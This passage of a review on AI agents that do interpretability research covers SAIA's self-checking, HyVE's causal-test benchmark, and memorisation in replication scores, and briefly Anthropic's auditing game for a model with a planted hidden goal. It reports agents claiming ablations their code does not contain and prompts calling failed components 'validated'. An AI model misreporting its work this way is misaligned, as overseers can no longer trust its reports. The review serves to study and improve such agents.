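Rott Shaham and colleagues did not measure whether using a fresh copy to describe the pictures works, since their tests with parts of the library missing never removed it. The effect may be limited, because the copy can correct how MAIA reads a picture, but MAIA still decides which pictures to make. If it makes only bowties, an unbiased description of five bowties does not make its hypothesis more or less likely. MAIA also chooses when to ask for a description, and the researchers saw it do so when earlier hypotheses had failed or the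 pictures were complicated. An agent that believes it has just been proved right is less likely to ask, although that is when it most needs an independent reading.

Keeping several rival hypotheses acts on the choice of experiment instead. An agent with only "bowties" in mind has no particular reason to draw a necklace. Once "anything at the neck" is on the list, it can ask where the two disagree. One way to make this precise is expected information gain:

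$$\text{IG} = H(\text{before}) - \mathbb{E}\left[H(\text{after})\right]$$

Here $H$ is the agent's uncertainty about which hypothesis is true, measured in bits, and the average is over the possible results. If the two hypotheses start out equally likely, the uncertainty is 1 bit. With the probabilities from the bowtie example, a necklace picture removes 0.62 bits on average, and a bowtie picture removes none. Jhaveri and colleagues mention earlier work that selects experiments this way. The method requires an explicit list of hypotheses with probabilities, which an agent that thinks in prose doesn't usually have.

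Several interpretability agents consider rival hypotheses, including Haklay and colleagues' agent and Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's explaining agent. Neither group measured how much this helps by comparing its agent with a version that considers one hypothesis at a time. Rival hypotheses also help only if one of them is correct. For example, an agent choosing between bowties, ties and collars may never consider that the answer is necklaces.

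### An agent that checks its own conclusion

The best-measured remedy is to make the agent test its conclusion before reporting it. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) introduces SAIA, which adds this step to MAIA and uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet as its backbone. SAIA looks for features that an image classifier relies on when it shouldn't, such as a classroom in the background when the model is supposed to recognise a teacher.

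SAIA first experiments much as MAIA does, until it reaches a conclusion. In one run it decided that a teddy bear detector prefers bears in educational settings. The check then begins:

1. A separate language model, which sees only the conclusion, writes ten prompts for pictures that should score high and ten for pictures that should score low. Every picture contains a teddy bear, but only the first ten have an educational setting.
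2. An image generator draws the pictures, and the detector scores them.
3. If the two groups' average scores are far enough apart, SAIA reports its conclusion.
4. If they aren't, SAIA gets all the pictures and scores back, works out what the high-scoring ones have in common, and starts a new round of experiments.

SAIA's conclusion about teddy bears failed the check. Pictures of a child playing with the bear scored highest, whatever the setting, so SAIA took that as its new hypothesis. The instructions for this step present the failed conclusion as the proposal of "a fellow scientist", which may make it easier to abandon, though Li and colleagues did not test that wording separately. Most runs end after two to four rounds. A run that reaches ten rounds costs about $3 and ends with SAIA reporting whichever conclusion did best.

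To measure the benefit, Li and colleagues built 130 object detectors, each with a known weakness. The detectors combine an ordinary detector with a second model that looks for an attribute. For example, a bird detector that relies on beaches gives its normal score to a bird on a beach and a lower score to a bird anywhere else. The researchers compared SAIA with a one-shot method in the style of MILAN, with a MAIA-style agent that used the same backbone and tools, and with the best of ten runs of such an agent.

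The test measured how often a description correctly predicted whether a new picture would get a high or low score. SAIA's descriptions improved with further rounds and ended up more accurate than those from all three alternatives. The comparison with ten runs matters most, because SAIA did better with typically fewer than ten rounds. The gain therefore came from how the agent used the failed check, rather than from extra attempts alone.

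However, this measure favors SAIA because SAIA's own check is nearly the same test. In a separate comparison that avoids this problem, GPT-4 compared two descriptions with the true weakness and chose the closer one. It chose SAIA's description about 60% of the time against each alternative, a real but modest improvement over the 50% that would mean no difference.

Ten further detectors relied on two attributes, and the check helped mainly with the five that needed both, such as a detector for benches that are wooden and on a beach. SAIA found both attributes for four of these five. The other five needed only one of the two, and SAIA found both for one of them. The MAIA-style agent did not find both attributes for any of the ten.

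An example with invented scores helps explain why SAIA can find both conditions when a detector requires both, but miss one when either is enough. Suppose a detector gives 0.8 to benches that meet its rule and 0.2 to all others. SAIA has concluded that the detector responds to wooden benches, and tests this on ten wooden benches and ten others. If the rule requires both wood and a beach, and two of the wooden benches are on beaches, the wooden benches average 0.32 and the others 0.20. The gap is small, so SAIA examines the two high-scoring benches and notices the sand. If either wood or a beach is enough, all ten wooden benches score 0.8, while the others average only 0.26 even if one of them is on a beach. The large gap seems to confirm SAIA's conclusion, so it stops without discovering that the detector also responds to benches on beaches.

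Li and colleagues likewise suggest that SAIA stops once it has found one attribute. That can't be the whole explanation, because on three of these five detectors it found neither attribute. For the bench detector it settled on traditional park benches with backrests in natural settings, probably because such benches are often made of wood.

The check also depends on which pictures the generator draws. Li and colleagues tested this with a tie detector that relies on the wearer being a man. They varied how often the generator drew a man when SAIA asked for "a person" in a tie. SAIA found the weakness at every setting, but it took more rounds when the generator drew mostly men. Pictures of men alone can't show whether the wearer's sex matters. Without this control, the generator nearly always drew a man when asked for a person wearing a tie.

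Another test replaced half of SAIA's requests with an empty prompt, so those pictures had nothing to do with the experiment. SAIA noticed and worked around the problem in 80% of these trials. It can also average the scores of several pictures made from the same prompt, a simple protection against the small samples that misled MAIA.

On ordinary models, SAIA found that CLIP relies on classrooms to recognise teachers and that YOLOv8, a detector for autonomous driving, relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. When the tests were repeated with real photographs instead of generated ones, the crosswalk result became stronger, with average scores of 0.49 with a crosswalk and 0.07 without one. But a weakness SAIA had found in CLIP's recognition of wine glasses almost disappeared, with scores of 0.21 and 0.20, so a conclusion that passes a check on generated pictures can still mean little for photographs.

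Li and colleagues don't claim to have removed confirmation bias. SAIA did worse on detectors with unusual preferences, such as one that responds more strongly to aprons on men. The researchers suspect that the backbone model's learned associations limited which hypotheses it generated. Self-checking improved these descriptions too, although it can reject a wrong hypothesis without producing the right one.

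### Combining many investigators

Anthropic tried to reduce fixation in its investigator agent by running many copies in parallel. Each copy starts without the others' early ideas, so if one fixates on a lead, the others may not. An agent running an outer loop then combines their findings. The success rate in the auditing game rose from 13% to 42%. The 42% is the rate for the whole system rather than a single investigator, although Anthropic's announcement gives it as the agent's win rate.

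If runs were independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ would find the hidden goal would be

$$1 - 0.87^n$$

This is 43% for four runs, 75% for ten and 94% for twenty. So four independent runs would be enough to match the published 42%, provided that somebody could pick out the winning report. With ten runs, one or two would be right on average and the rest would be wrong, and the reports don't come with grades. If the loop recognises the right answer with probability $q$ whenever at least one run has found it, the success rate is

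$$q \, (1 - 0.87^n)$$

With ten runs, a rate of 42% would mean $q$ is 0.56. A loop that picked one report at random would stay at 13%, however many copies it ran.

Voting among investigators doesn't solve the problem. In a hypothetical case, one of ten investigators finds that the target exploits reward models, four report a commercial bias, and the other five each report something different. The commercial bias wins because it is the obvious early lead, so four copies fixated on it. Stated confidence is no more reliable. The agent in the published run was 95% sure of an explanation that left out the planted goal. Evidence that a reader can check is more useful. An investigator that found the training documents about reward models can quote them, and the outer loop can verify that they explain both the chocolate and the bottled water.

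The formula for $q$ also assumes that the loop only chooses between finished reports. Anthropic's loop combines findings, so it might reach the right answer from pieces that no single investigator had put together. The two published rates don't show how much of the gain came from combining findings and how much came from having more attempts.

Scoring a method by whether any attempt succeeds ignores the difficulty of recognising which attempt is right. In the number game, a model counts as successful if any guess in 45 turns matches the rule, even if it later abandons that guess. In a real audit, a person has to recognise the right answer. Anthropic's red-teaming agent, for example, produced many suspicious conversations that a human then had to review. Goodfire runs several agents on the same question and names human checking as the main bottleneck.

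Goodfire treats agreement between its agents as a kind of replication. This is reasonable when the agents take different approaches, which Goodfire says they typically do. But copies of one model share the same tendencies, so their errors are not independent. If every copy tests a neuron only on bowties, they may all report that it detects bowties, and ten such reports would be hardly better evidence than one.

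## Experiments that do not test the claim

An agent can form a sensible hypothesis, run a causal test, get the result it predicted, and still have no evidence that the hypothesis is right. In one published plan, HyVE hypothesised that the attention head that computes a running fraction of "x"s does so by combining signals from earlier positions. It planned to replace the head's output with its average and see how much the network's answers changed. A change would show that the network needs the head, but not how the head weighs the letters, so the test could not have disproved HyVE's false claim that the head attends mostly to "x"s.

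### Good hypotheses, weaker plans

Khan and colleagues rated this step of HyVE's work separately from its final answers, on 17 components from ten networks. They rated from 0 to 2 whether each hypothesis followed from what HyVE had observed, and, on the same scale, whether the planned experiment would support or refute that hypothesis. The last column of the table gives the share of HyVE's code runs across the whole benchmark that finished without an error.

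| Backbone | Hypothesis fits observations | Plan tests hypothesis | Code ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.94 | 1.71 | 0.52 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.94 | 1.41 | 0.80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.94 | 1.24 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 1.41 | 0.71 | 0.62 |

For each of the three proprietary backbones, 16 of the 17 hypotheses followed fully from the observations. Only seven of Qwen's did, and most of the others added details that were not in the observations. All four backbones scored lower on their plans than on their hypotheses.

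The size of that drop is uncertain. A single rater, one of the paper's authors, scored the hypotheses, while two people rated each plan and the lower score counted. Using the lower score by itself pulls the plan scores down. The two raters also agreed much less about plans (a kappa of 0.37) than about HyVE's final descriptions (0.83). The order of the backbones is more reliable, because two language-model judges that scored every plan in the benchmark ranked the backbones the same way.

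### Two faulty plans

One network in the benchmark labels each word as spam or not spam, so "Hi offer free" gives "not spam, spam, spam". Its MLP layer checks each word against a list of keywords. HyVE observed only that the layer was strongly active at every position and that a few neurons dominated. It hypothesised that the layer detects spam patterns at particular positions by combining information from earlier words. To test this, it planned to patch the layer's output at the spam words, replace neuron 31's activation with its average, and look for a drop in performance.

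A drop would be equally likely under the hypothesis and the correct description, as with the five bowtie pictures. It could have been predicted before HyVE had any hypothesis, since HyVE's instructions state that every listed component matters for the task. The plan also doesn't test the part of the claim about earlier words. A simple test would be to compare the layer's output at "offer" in "Hi offer" and "free offer". If the layer combines information from earlier words, the two outputs should differ.

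The other network multiplies each number in a list by the length of the list, so (2, 4, 6) becomes (6, 12, 18). Its MLP layer computes the length. HyVE observed strong activity in the layer, with different neurons dominating at different positions, and hypothesised that the layer applies a non-linear transformation to each token. It planned to replace the three most active neurons with their averages and check whether neuron 84 had a causal effect. Khan and colleagues judged that this plan did not test any part of the claim.

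Much of the problem is that the hypothesis is true of almost any MLP layer, since such layers normally apply a non-linear transformation at each position, so it predicts nothing specific to this one. HyVE could test whether the layer carries the length by running the network on (2, 4, 6) with the layer's output at those three positions taken from a run on (2, 4, 6, 8). If the layer carries the length, the network should multiply by four and return (8, 16, 24). If the layer only transforms each number by itself, the answer should stay the same, because the first three numbers are the same in both lists.

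Khan and colleagues do not name the backbones that wrote these two plans. The second example may also be unusually bad. Its hypothesis scored 0 for ignoring the observations, and none of the hypotheses on the 17 rated components scored that low.

### Code that does not run

GPT-5.4 wrote the best plans, but almost half of its code runs failed. The errors, which several backbones made, were mostly ordinary programming mistakes, such as giving arrays the wrong shape, calling library functions incorrectly, or not accounting for a marker at the start of the text that shifts every position by one. Sometimes the code worked but did not store its output in the variable that HyVE reads.

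Code for causal tests can be harder to write than code that only observes. Khan and colleagues also ran HyVE with just one of its two stages. Qwen's code ran 85% of the time when it only had to observe and 46% when it only had to intervene. Gemini's code ran 80% and 61% of the time, while GPT-5.4 and Claude showed no difference.

A bug can also lead HyVE to reject a correct hypothesis and look for a new explanation. HyVE must reach a verdict even if all its attempts to run code fail, and it has to treat an ambiguous result as a refutation.

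Khan and colleagues use this to explain why the best planner, GPT-5.4, did not give the best explanations. It described components less well than Claude or Gemini and left more of them without an accepted hypothesis. However, good plans could also leave more components without an accepted hypothesis, because a sound test rejects wrong hypotheses that a weak one would let through. Claude's hypotheses passed most often and its plans were the weakest of the three, so some of its success at reaching a conclusion may come from tests that were easy to pass.

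### Right answers without a test

Claude Code, the general-purpose coding agent, often ran no causal test when nothing required one. Khan and colleagues gave it 31 of the networks, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the backbone and the same information as HyVE, but without HyVE's fixed stages. It intervened on the network in 15 cases and only observed it in 12. In the other four, it worked out the task from the example inputs and outputs without loading the model.

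Claude Code still identified the networks' tasks as often as HyVE did, about 77% of the time, but HyVE was better at tagging and describing the components. The examples often reveal the task, so comparing the agents only on task identification would wrongly suggest that causal tests make no difference.

*Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) explains why reading a successful run more closely does not solve this problem. Two agents could take exactly the same steps and reach the same correct answer, even though only one of them would have changed its answer if the data had been different. A judge who sees only that run cannot tell the two agents apart, so somebody has to change the evidence and run the agent again.

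Zhang and Li tested whether agents' answers depended on the evidence, using 18 biology questions about single-cell data. For each question, they made one version of the data without the evidence for the right answer and another in which the evidence pointed to a different answer. A correct answer counted as grounded in the evidence only if the agent changed or qualified it on the first version and switched to the new answer on the second. Agents built on three Claude models, including the recent Opus 5.5, answered 95% of the questions correctly. They answered 83% correctly with no data, and only 41% of their answers were both correct and grounded.

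In one run, the researchers had deleted the gene that was the right answer. The agent noticed that the gene was missing and chose it anyway, as "the only option left". Multiple-choice questions make this kind of guess easy, but the agents also relied on prior knowledge. When Zhang and Li replaced the gene names with meaningless codes on ten questions, the share of runs that followed the reversed evidence rose from 58% to 93%. The agents could analyse the data, but often kept their prior beliefs when the results contradicted them.

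Researchers could run a similar test on circuits by showing an agent examples from a network that computes the fraction of "x"s, but giving it the components of a network that computes the fraction of "a"s. An agent that tests the components should report the conflict, while one that relies on the examples would describe the wrong network.

Agents often leave claims untested in other sciences too. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) studied agents in eight scientific domains, using more than 25,000 runs on older models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Agents stated hypotheses without designing an experiment to test them in 53% of the runs analysed, and ignored evidence they had gathered in 68%. A language model labelled the runs, so the exact percentages depend on its judgement.

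### Adding three numbers

Every listed component in the small benchmark networks matters, but a real language model also contains components that only look important. Khan and colleagues included some of these when they tried HyVE on a circuit in Llama-3-8B that answers prompts such as "12+7+30=".

*All for One* (Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues, 2025) had found the main route that the numbers take through this model. The tokens do not need to exchange information about the particular numbers until layer 15. Attention heads in layers 15 and 16 then bring the three numbers to the last token, where the later layers compute the sum. When the researchers blocked every other route between tokens, the model still solved 99.5% of the three-number additions it had solved before. It solved almost none of the word problems, so the circuit explains only direct arithmetic.

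Khan and colleagues chose ten components and worked out their roles by intervening on them. The full model answered all 99 test prompts correctly. The table gives the model's accuracy with one component switched off.

| Component | Role | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 16, head 21 | brings the first number | 0.19 |
| Layer 15, head 13 | brings the second number | 0.37 |
| Layer 15, head 3 | brings the third number | 0.75 |
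| Layer 15, head 31 | backup for the third number | 0.98 |
| Layer 16, head 1 | further backup for the third number | 1.00 |
| Layer 20, MLP | helps to compute the sum | 0.74 |
| Layer 29, MLP | output favours the answer, but not needed | 1.00 |
| Layer 31, MLP | output favours the answer, but not needed | 0.99 |
| Layer 26, head 3 | output favours the answer, but not needed | 1.00 |
| Layer 28, head 18 | output favours the answer, but not needed | 1.00 |

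The last four can mislead an agent that relies on the logit lens. The model does just as well without head 18 in layer 28, but the head appears to write the answer because the correct sum is among the lens's top three words on 46% of prompts. By that layer the answer is probably already in the residual stream, so a component can repeat it without having computed it.

Three people rated HyVE's description of each component, and the majority decided.

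| Backbone | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Gemini often treated a strong logit-lens reading or a head's attention pattern as proof that the component caused the answer. Four of the ten components were traps, but Gemini also misdescribed at least three of the other six. It had produced the best descriptions of any backbone on the benchmark, which uses small networks in which every component matters. That score was a poor guide to its performance on this circuit, although ten components are too few to rank the backbones.

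A good test can correct a mistake, as it did when HyVE, with Claude as its backbone, studied head 1 in layer 16. The head attends mostly to the third number, so HyVE hypothesised that it was the main carrier of that number and predicted that accuracy would fall sharply without it. Accuracy did not fall, so HyVE rejected the hypothesis. It then proposed that the head is a backup, which should matter only when the two stronger heads for the third number are switched off. In the researchers' own measurements, switching off those two heads lowers accuracy to 0.41, and switching off head 1 as well lowers it to 0.12. HyVE found the same pattern in its test and accepted the new hypothesis.

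The backup head looks useless when it is removed alone, and so can a name mover. Two of the four traps, the late MLP layers, might compensate for each other in the same way. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that parts outside a circuit's main mechanism can still handle unusual inputs. The model can still add these numbers when any one of the four is removed, which is enough to reject the claim that one of them alone produces the answer.

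### Making the agent test its claim

HyVE's main remedy is a required causal test. To measure its value, Khan and colleagues reran the benchmark without the validation stage, so HyVE's initial hypothesis became its explanation. They also ran HyVE without the observation stage. The table shows the quality of the component descriptions, then the share of tasks identified correctly.

| Backbone | Full HyVE | No observation | No validation |
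|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.46 / 0.63 | 0.47 / 0.59 | 0.45 / 0.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.58 / 0.75 | 0.50 / 0.57 | 0.51 / 0.65 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.59 / 0.83 | 0.52 / 0.73 | 0.53 / 0.69 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 0.25 / 0.25 | 0.21 / 0.23 | 0.24 / 0.24 |

Validation helped Claude and Gemini but made almost no difference to GPT-5.4 and Qwen, the two backbones whose code failed most. This supports the view that GPT-5.4 planned good experiments but wrote broken code for them. Without validation, its descriptions still scored 0.06 lower than Claude's and 0.08 lower than Gemini's, about half the gaps seen with the full system, so failed tests explain only part of its lower score.

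The gains are modest even for the better backbone models. Khan and colleagues argue that validation is necessary anyway, because a correct guess is not yet a mechanistic explanation. They are right, but requiring validation guarantees only that the agent runs some causal test, which may not test the claim. Both faulty plans came from a system that requires validation.

Stating a prediction in advance makes it harder to explain away a bad result. HyVE has to state one, but its published prompt only requires it to describe the results expected if the hypothesis is correct. In the spam example, HyVE predicted a drop in performance. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues that scientists learn to ask what the evidence would look like if they were wrong, and that current agents do not do so reliably. The prompt could require HyVE to also predict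 the results expected if the hypothesis is wrong, and to reject any plan in which the two predictions are the same. Nobody appears to have tested this change on HyVE, though it would take little effort to try.

Broken code has more practical remedies. Khan and colleagues suggest a library of ready-made functions to reduce errors. Haklay and colleagues take this furthest by giving their agent four fixed functions. Goodfire recommends letting agents work in a notebook that keeps the model and all variables in memory, so they can fix one faulty step and rerun it. HyVE's environment loads the model in advance but discards the agent's own variables after every run, so the agent has to recompute any earlier results it needs.

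A workflow does not fully make up for a weak backbone model. Ríos-García and colleagues found that the backbone's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained differences in success, while the software around it accounted for only 1.5%. But they compared only two general-purpose setups, neither designed to force a causal test, so a setup that does force one could still help. HyVE's results are consistent with both points, since its stages helped Claude and Gemini but Qwen remained far behind in every version.

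Agents built on newer models may also fail at a different stage. Tan and colleagues studied how agents built on models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol searched for features. The agents could design comparisons that ruled out false candidates, but they often misread the measurements.

Khan and colleagues want tests that fail or never run to stay visible to a human reviewer. HyVE itself makes this difficult because the prompts for its final stages describe all components as "validated", even those whose last hypothesis failed its test.

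*Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (Takahara and Mizoguchi, 2026) describes a record that would prevent this. Its agent, which works on materials science problems, gives every hypothesis a probability and enters each test and change of belief in a log that it can add to but not edit. Only evidence that passes a check can change the probability. The agent can mark a hypothesis as supported only at 0.8 or above and as refuted only at 0.2 or below, and anything it can't settle stays on record with a reason.

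A complete log can still record weak tests. In Takahara and Mizoguchi's experiments, every hypothesis that started with a probability above 0.7 ended up supported. They acknowledge that the agent may have been right about all of them, or may not have tested them severely enough. A reviewer can find out which only by examining the experiments, including their code. *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* reports that agents sometimes claim to have run ablations that their code does not contain.

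## Comparing an agent's explanations with published findings

Reviewing an agent's experiments and code takes a long time. A quicker check is to give the agent a circuit that human researchers have already explained and see whether it reaches the same explanation. Haklay and colleagues tested their agent this way on six published circuits, then used the results to show how this kind of replication can mislead.

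### Three ways to score a match

The published descriptions of each circuit's groups serve as the answer key. GPT-5, the judge model, matches each of the agent's descriptions to the closest one in the key, and can pick the same one any number of times. Haklay and colleagues calculated three scores:

- Component functionality accuracy is the share of components whose individual descriptions GPT-5 matched to the right published group.
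- Cluster functionality accuracy applies the same test to the agent's own groups, using one description per group.
- Component assignment accuracy ignores the descriptions and the judge. It measures only whether the agent put the same components together as the researchers did.

If the agent forms $m$ groups $K_1, \dots, K_m$, the cluster functionality accuracy is

$$\frac{1}{m}\left(\frac{n_1}{|K_1|} + \dots + \frac{n_m}{|K_m|}\right)$$

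Here $|K_j|$ is the number of components in the agent's group $K_j$, and $n_j$ is the number of those that belong to the published group GPT-5 chose for it. For component assignment accuracy, an algorithm pairs the agent's groups with the published ones so that as many components as possible are in both groups of a pair. The score is the share of components for which this is true.

The acronym circuit in GPT-2 small has eight heads in three published groups. Four letter movers copy the next capital letter, three "fuzzy previous token" heads pass information from word to word, and one bridge head connects the two groups. Suppose an agent forms two groups, one with the letter movers and the bridge head, and the other with the three fuzzy previous token heads. Seven of the eight heads are then in the right group, so the assignment accuracy is 0.875. If GPT-5 matches both group descriptions correctly,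 the cluster functionality accuracy is the average of 4/5 and 3/3, or 0.9. But if the agent describes the second group so badly that GPT-5 matches it to the bridge head, this score falls to 0.4 while the assignment accuracy stays the same.

Both the agent and the one-shot system scored fairly high on all three measures, but a high score is more impressive on some tasks than on others. The table shows the component functionality score a program would get, without running any experiments, by giving every component the most common role in its circuit.

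| Task | Components | Largest published group | Score for always choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | 18 | 4 | 22% |
| Indirect object, Pythia-160M | 14 | 4 | 29% |
| Coloured objects | 27 | 11 | 41% |
| Acronyms | 8 | 4 | 50% |
| Entity tracking | 64 | 40 | 63% |
| Greater-than | 12 | 8 | 67% |

An accuracy of 65% would therefore be strong evidence of understanding on the indirect-object circuits and almost none on the last two.

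### Doubtful answers in the key

An agent can also lose points for a correct explanation when the published one is inaccurate. The published analysis of Pythia-160M, a small open model, describes head 2.6 as a previous-token head, which attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments did not consistently show this pattern. Haklay and colleagues then tested the head on 150 examples from the Pile, a large collection of text, and the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of them.

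This result doesn't prove the published label wrong, because the original researchers were explaining how the model completes sentences about two people, and the head may behave more regularly on those sentences than on general text. But someone who read only the label would expect far more than 42%, so the label is at best a description of what the head does on one kind of prompt. The head is one of 14 in the circuit, so this doubt affects at most seven points of the score.

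The doubts about the entity-tracking circuit in LLaMA-7B matter more. The prompts list objects in boxes and end with an unfinished sentence such as "Box F contains the". The published analysis classifies 40 heads as value fetchers, which attend to the object in the right box and copy it to the end of the prompt. Haklay and colleagues tested all 40 on 500 examples. They measured how often each head attended most to the correct object, how often the head's top word under the logit lens was a wrong object from the prompt, and how often replacing the head's output made the correct answer at least one percentage point more likely. The table shows the results for three of the heads.

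| Head | Attends most to correct object | Top word is a wrong object | Replacing it helps the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 15, head 5 | 90% | 0% | 15% |
| Layer 24, head 5 | 17% | 66% | 18% |
| Layer 14, head 13 | 2% | 0% | 11% |

The first head fits its label well. The second usually promotes the wrong object, and the third almost never attends to the right one. Of the 40 heads, 28 attended most to the correct object in less than half of the examples, and six of those did so in 17% or less. The example prompt that Haklay and colleagues publish contains seven objects, so a head that attended to one of them at random would score 14%.

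The replacement test is weaker evidence against the label, because no head exceeded 18% on it. The group may well fetch the right object even though many of its heads don't do so reliably. But the key for replication gives all 40 heads the same description. An agent could therefore lose the point for correctly reporting that head 5 in layer 24 tends to promote a wrong object, and would gain it by calling that head a value fetcher.

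### False claims and good experiments

GPT-5 only has to pick the closest published description, so a false claim doesn't affect the result as long as the rest of the text fits the right group. "Name mover" would still be the best match for the agent's report on head 9.9, despite the report's doubtful claim that the head carries a position and not a name. Khan and colleagues graded more strictly, and HyVE could lose half the marks for a description over one wrong claim about the mechanism.

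A score based only on conclusions also gives no credit for useful experiments. In one such experiment, the agent tried the sentence "Mark wrote and James read the letter, Mark then handed it to" to find out what the head does when both people have acted. In another, it mentioned the same person twice to see whether position or identity mattered more. Haklay and colleagues point out that two researchers can reach the same conclusion in very different ways, and such a score rates them equally.

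Rewarding good experiments would be difficult because someone would have to grade them, and the two people who graded HyVE's plans for causal tests agreed only modestly with each other.

### Remembering the paper

The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small is one of the best-known results in interpretability, and descriptions of it are in language models' training data. Haklay and colleagues gave the circuit's name and one example sentence to Claude Opus 4.1, the model their agent runs on, and asked it to list the attention heads and their roles. Claude had no web access and ran no experiments. Its published answer puts 16 of the 18 heads in the right groups. It omits the two negative name movers, which lower the probability of the name they attend to, and adds one head that is not in the answer key.

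A system that copied this list would score 89% on component functionality. Neither the agent nor the one-shot system reproduced the published findings perfectly. Claude also never mentioned that it recognised the task, and most of its explanations did not use the original paper's terms. One exception was the one-shot system's description of head 9.9 as implementing a "name mover" pattern. If the researchers had not asked Claude directly, they could easily have missed that it knew the answers.

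The judge, GPT-5, had also seen the circuit in its training data, but it recalled less, placing only six of the 18 heads in the right category. That recall could still affect the scores. The agent's report on head 9.9 begins with the layer and head number, so if GPT-5 saw the text unaltered, it could have recalled the head's role instead of judging the description. Removing the numbers before judging would prevent this.

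A model can also guess an answer it has never read. When asked about the entity-tracking circuit, Claude said each time that it didn't recognise the circuit, but it often produced a plausible outline that resembled the published one. In one answer, early heads link each object to its box, middle heads move this information around, and late heads find the right box and copy the object.

This kind of guess could earn a high score on individual heads. All 40 value fetchers are in layer 14 or later, and all 14 heads that the published analysis calls position detectors are in layer 11 or earlier. A program that labelled every head from layer 14 onwards a value fetcher, and every earlier one a position detector, would label 54 of the 64 components (84%) correctly. Choosing layer 14 as the boundary requires knowing the answer, but a model that associates late heads with retrieval already has most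 of the rule.

Khan and colleagues took more care to avoid these problems. They left the two indirect-object networks out of their benchmark because an agent might remember the published circuit. For their test on Llama-3-8B, they chose an arithmetic circuit first described after the reported training cutoffs of the proprietary backbones. They also worked out the roles of its ten components themselves, so the agent had no published list to remember.

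### Shuffling the results

If Claude answered from memory, it would do equally well with meaningless experimental results. Haklay and colleagues tested this on the indirect-object task by mixing each result with a randomly shuffled copy of itself:

$$(1 - \alpha) \cdot \text{original result} + \alpha \cdot \text{shuffled result}$$

At $\alpha = 0$ the results are genuine, and at $\alpha = 1$ they are pure noise. The researchers shuffled all three kinds of evidence, moving the logit lens's probabilities and the effects of patching to random words, and attention weights to random tokens. They tested $\alpha$ at 0 and from 0.5 to 1 in steps of 0.1, with three random seeds for each value.

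Both the agent and the one-shot system did nearly as well as before up to about 0.7, and then their accuracy fell sharply. This is good evidence that they use their experimental results, since a system that recited the paper would have been unaffected.

The flat stretch up to 0.7 is harder to interpret. In one of the agent's initial results, head 9.9 puts 0.81 of its attention on "Joseph", the correct name. Suppose "the" originally gets 0.01 and the shuffled copy swaps the two values. With $\alpha = 0.7$, "Joseph" ends up with $0.3 \times 0.81 + 0.7 \times 0.01 = 0.25$ and "the" with $0.3 \times 0.01 + 0.7 \times 0.81 = 0.57$, so the false peak is more than twice as high as the real one.

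A careful reader could identify this head without having heard of name movers, so a correct answer isn't necessarily evidence of memory. That single result is misleading on its own, but both systems see results for ten prompts. If each result is shuffled separately, the false peak lands on a different kind of word each time, while the smaller peak stays on the correct name. Haklay and colleagues also mention that the systems may have recovered the original structure despite the noise.

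Memory could help in a way this experiment cannot detect. A model that knows the circuit's six roles only needs enough evidence to choose between them, so it could tolerate far more noise than a model that had to work out the roles itself. That would also produce a flat stretch followed by a fall. The agent is also told to base its conclusions only on actual experimental results, so a model that obeyed might describe pure noise even though it remembered the right answer.

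Haklay and colleagues reasonably conclude only that memorisation can't fully explain the results. A more direct test would give the agent real results from one head labelled as another. For example, it could be told to study head 9.9 but receive every result from head 0.1, which detects repeated names. An agent that follows the evidence should report a head that detects repetition, while one that relies on memory should report a name mover, which is the published role of head 9.9.

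### Checking groups by swapping weights

Haklay and colleagues also propose a check that doesn't require known correct answers. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output. Each head has two sets of weights. The key and query matrices (KQ) determine which tokens it attends to, and the value and output matrices (OV) determine what it writes to the residual stream. The researchers swap one set at a time and compare the model's next-word probabilities before and after.

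Their measure of the change is the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For two sets of probabilities $P$ and $Q$, the divergence is

$$\text{JSD}(P, Q) = H\left(\frac{P + Q}{2}\right) - \frac{H(P) + H(Q)}{2}$$

where $H$ is the uncertainty in bits. It is 0 if $P$ and $Q$ are identical and 1 if they have no words in common. The distance between heads $h_1$ and $h_2$ averages the effects of the two swaps:

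$$\text{dist}(h_1, h_2) = \frac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{\text{JSD}_{KQ}(h_1, h_2)} + \sqrt{\text{JSD}_{OV}(h_1, h_2)}\right)$$

In an example with invented numbers, the model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.8, and all other words count as one alternative. Swapping the KQ weights of two name movers lowers this to 0.75, and so does swapping their OV weights. For each swap, the square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the original and new predictions is 0.05, so the distance between the heads, which is the average of the two values, is also 0.05. Swapping a name mover's weights with those of a head that detects repeated names lowers the probability of "Mary" further, to 0.3 for the KQ swap and 0.5 for the OV swap. The square roots are then 0.44 and 0.27, so the distance is 0.35.

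The researchers measured every pair of heads in a circuit on 40 prompts. They then scored each grouping with the silhouette score, a standard measure of how well clusters hold together. For one head, it is

$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

where $a$ is the head's average distance to the other heads in its group, and $b$ is its average distance to the heads in the nearest other group. In the invented example, a name mover grouped with other name movers has $a = 0.05$ and $b = 0.35$, which gives 0.86. If an agent grouped it with the heads that detect repetition, the score would be −0.86. The score for a whole grouping is the average over its heads.

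The table shows the scores for random groupings, published groupings, and the average and best run of each system. The last column gives Kendall's rank correlation between this score and component assignment accuracy. It is 1 if the two measures rank the groupings in the same order and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated. The greater-than task is missing, probably because all its attention heads belong to one published group.

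| Task | Random | Published | Agent, average / best | One-shot, average / best | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
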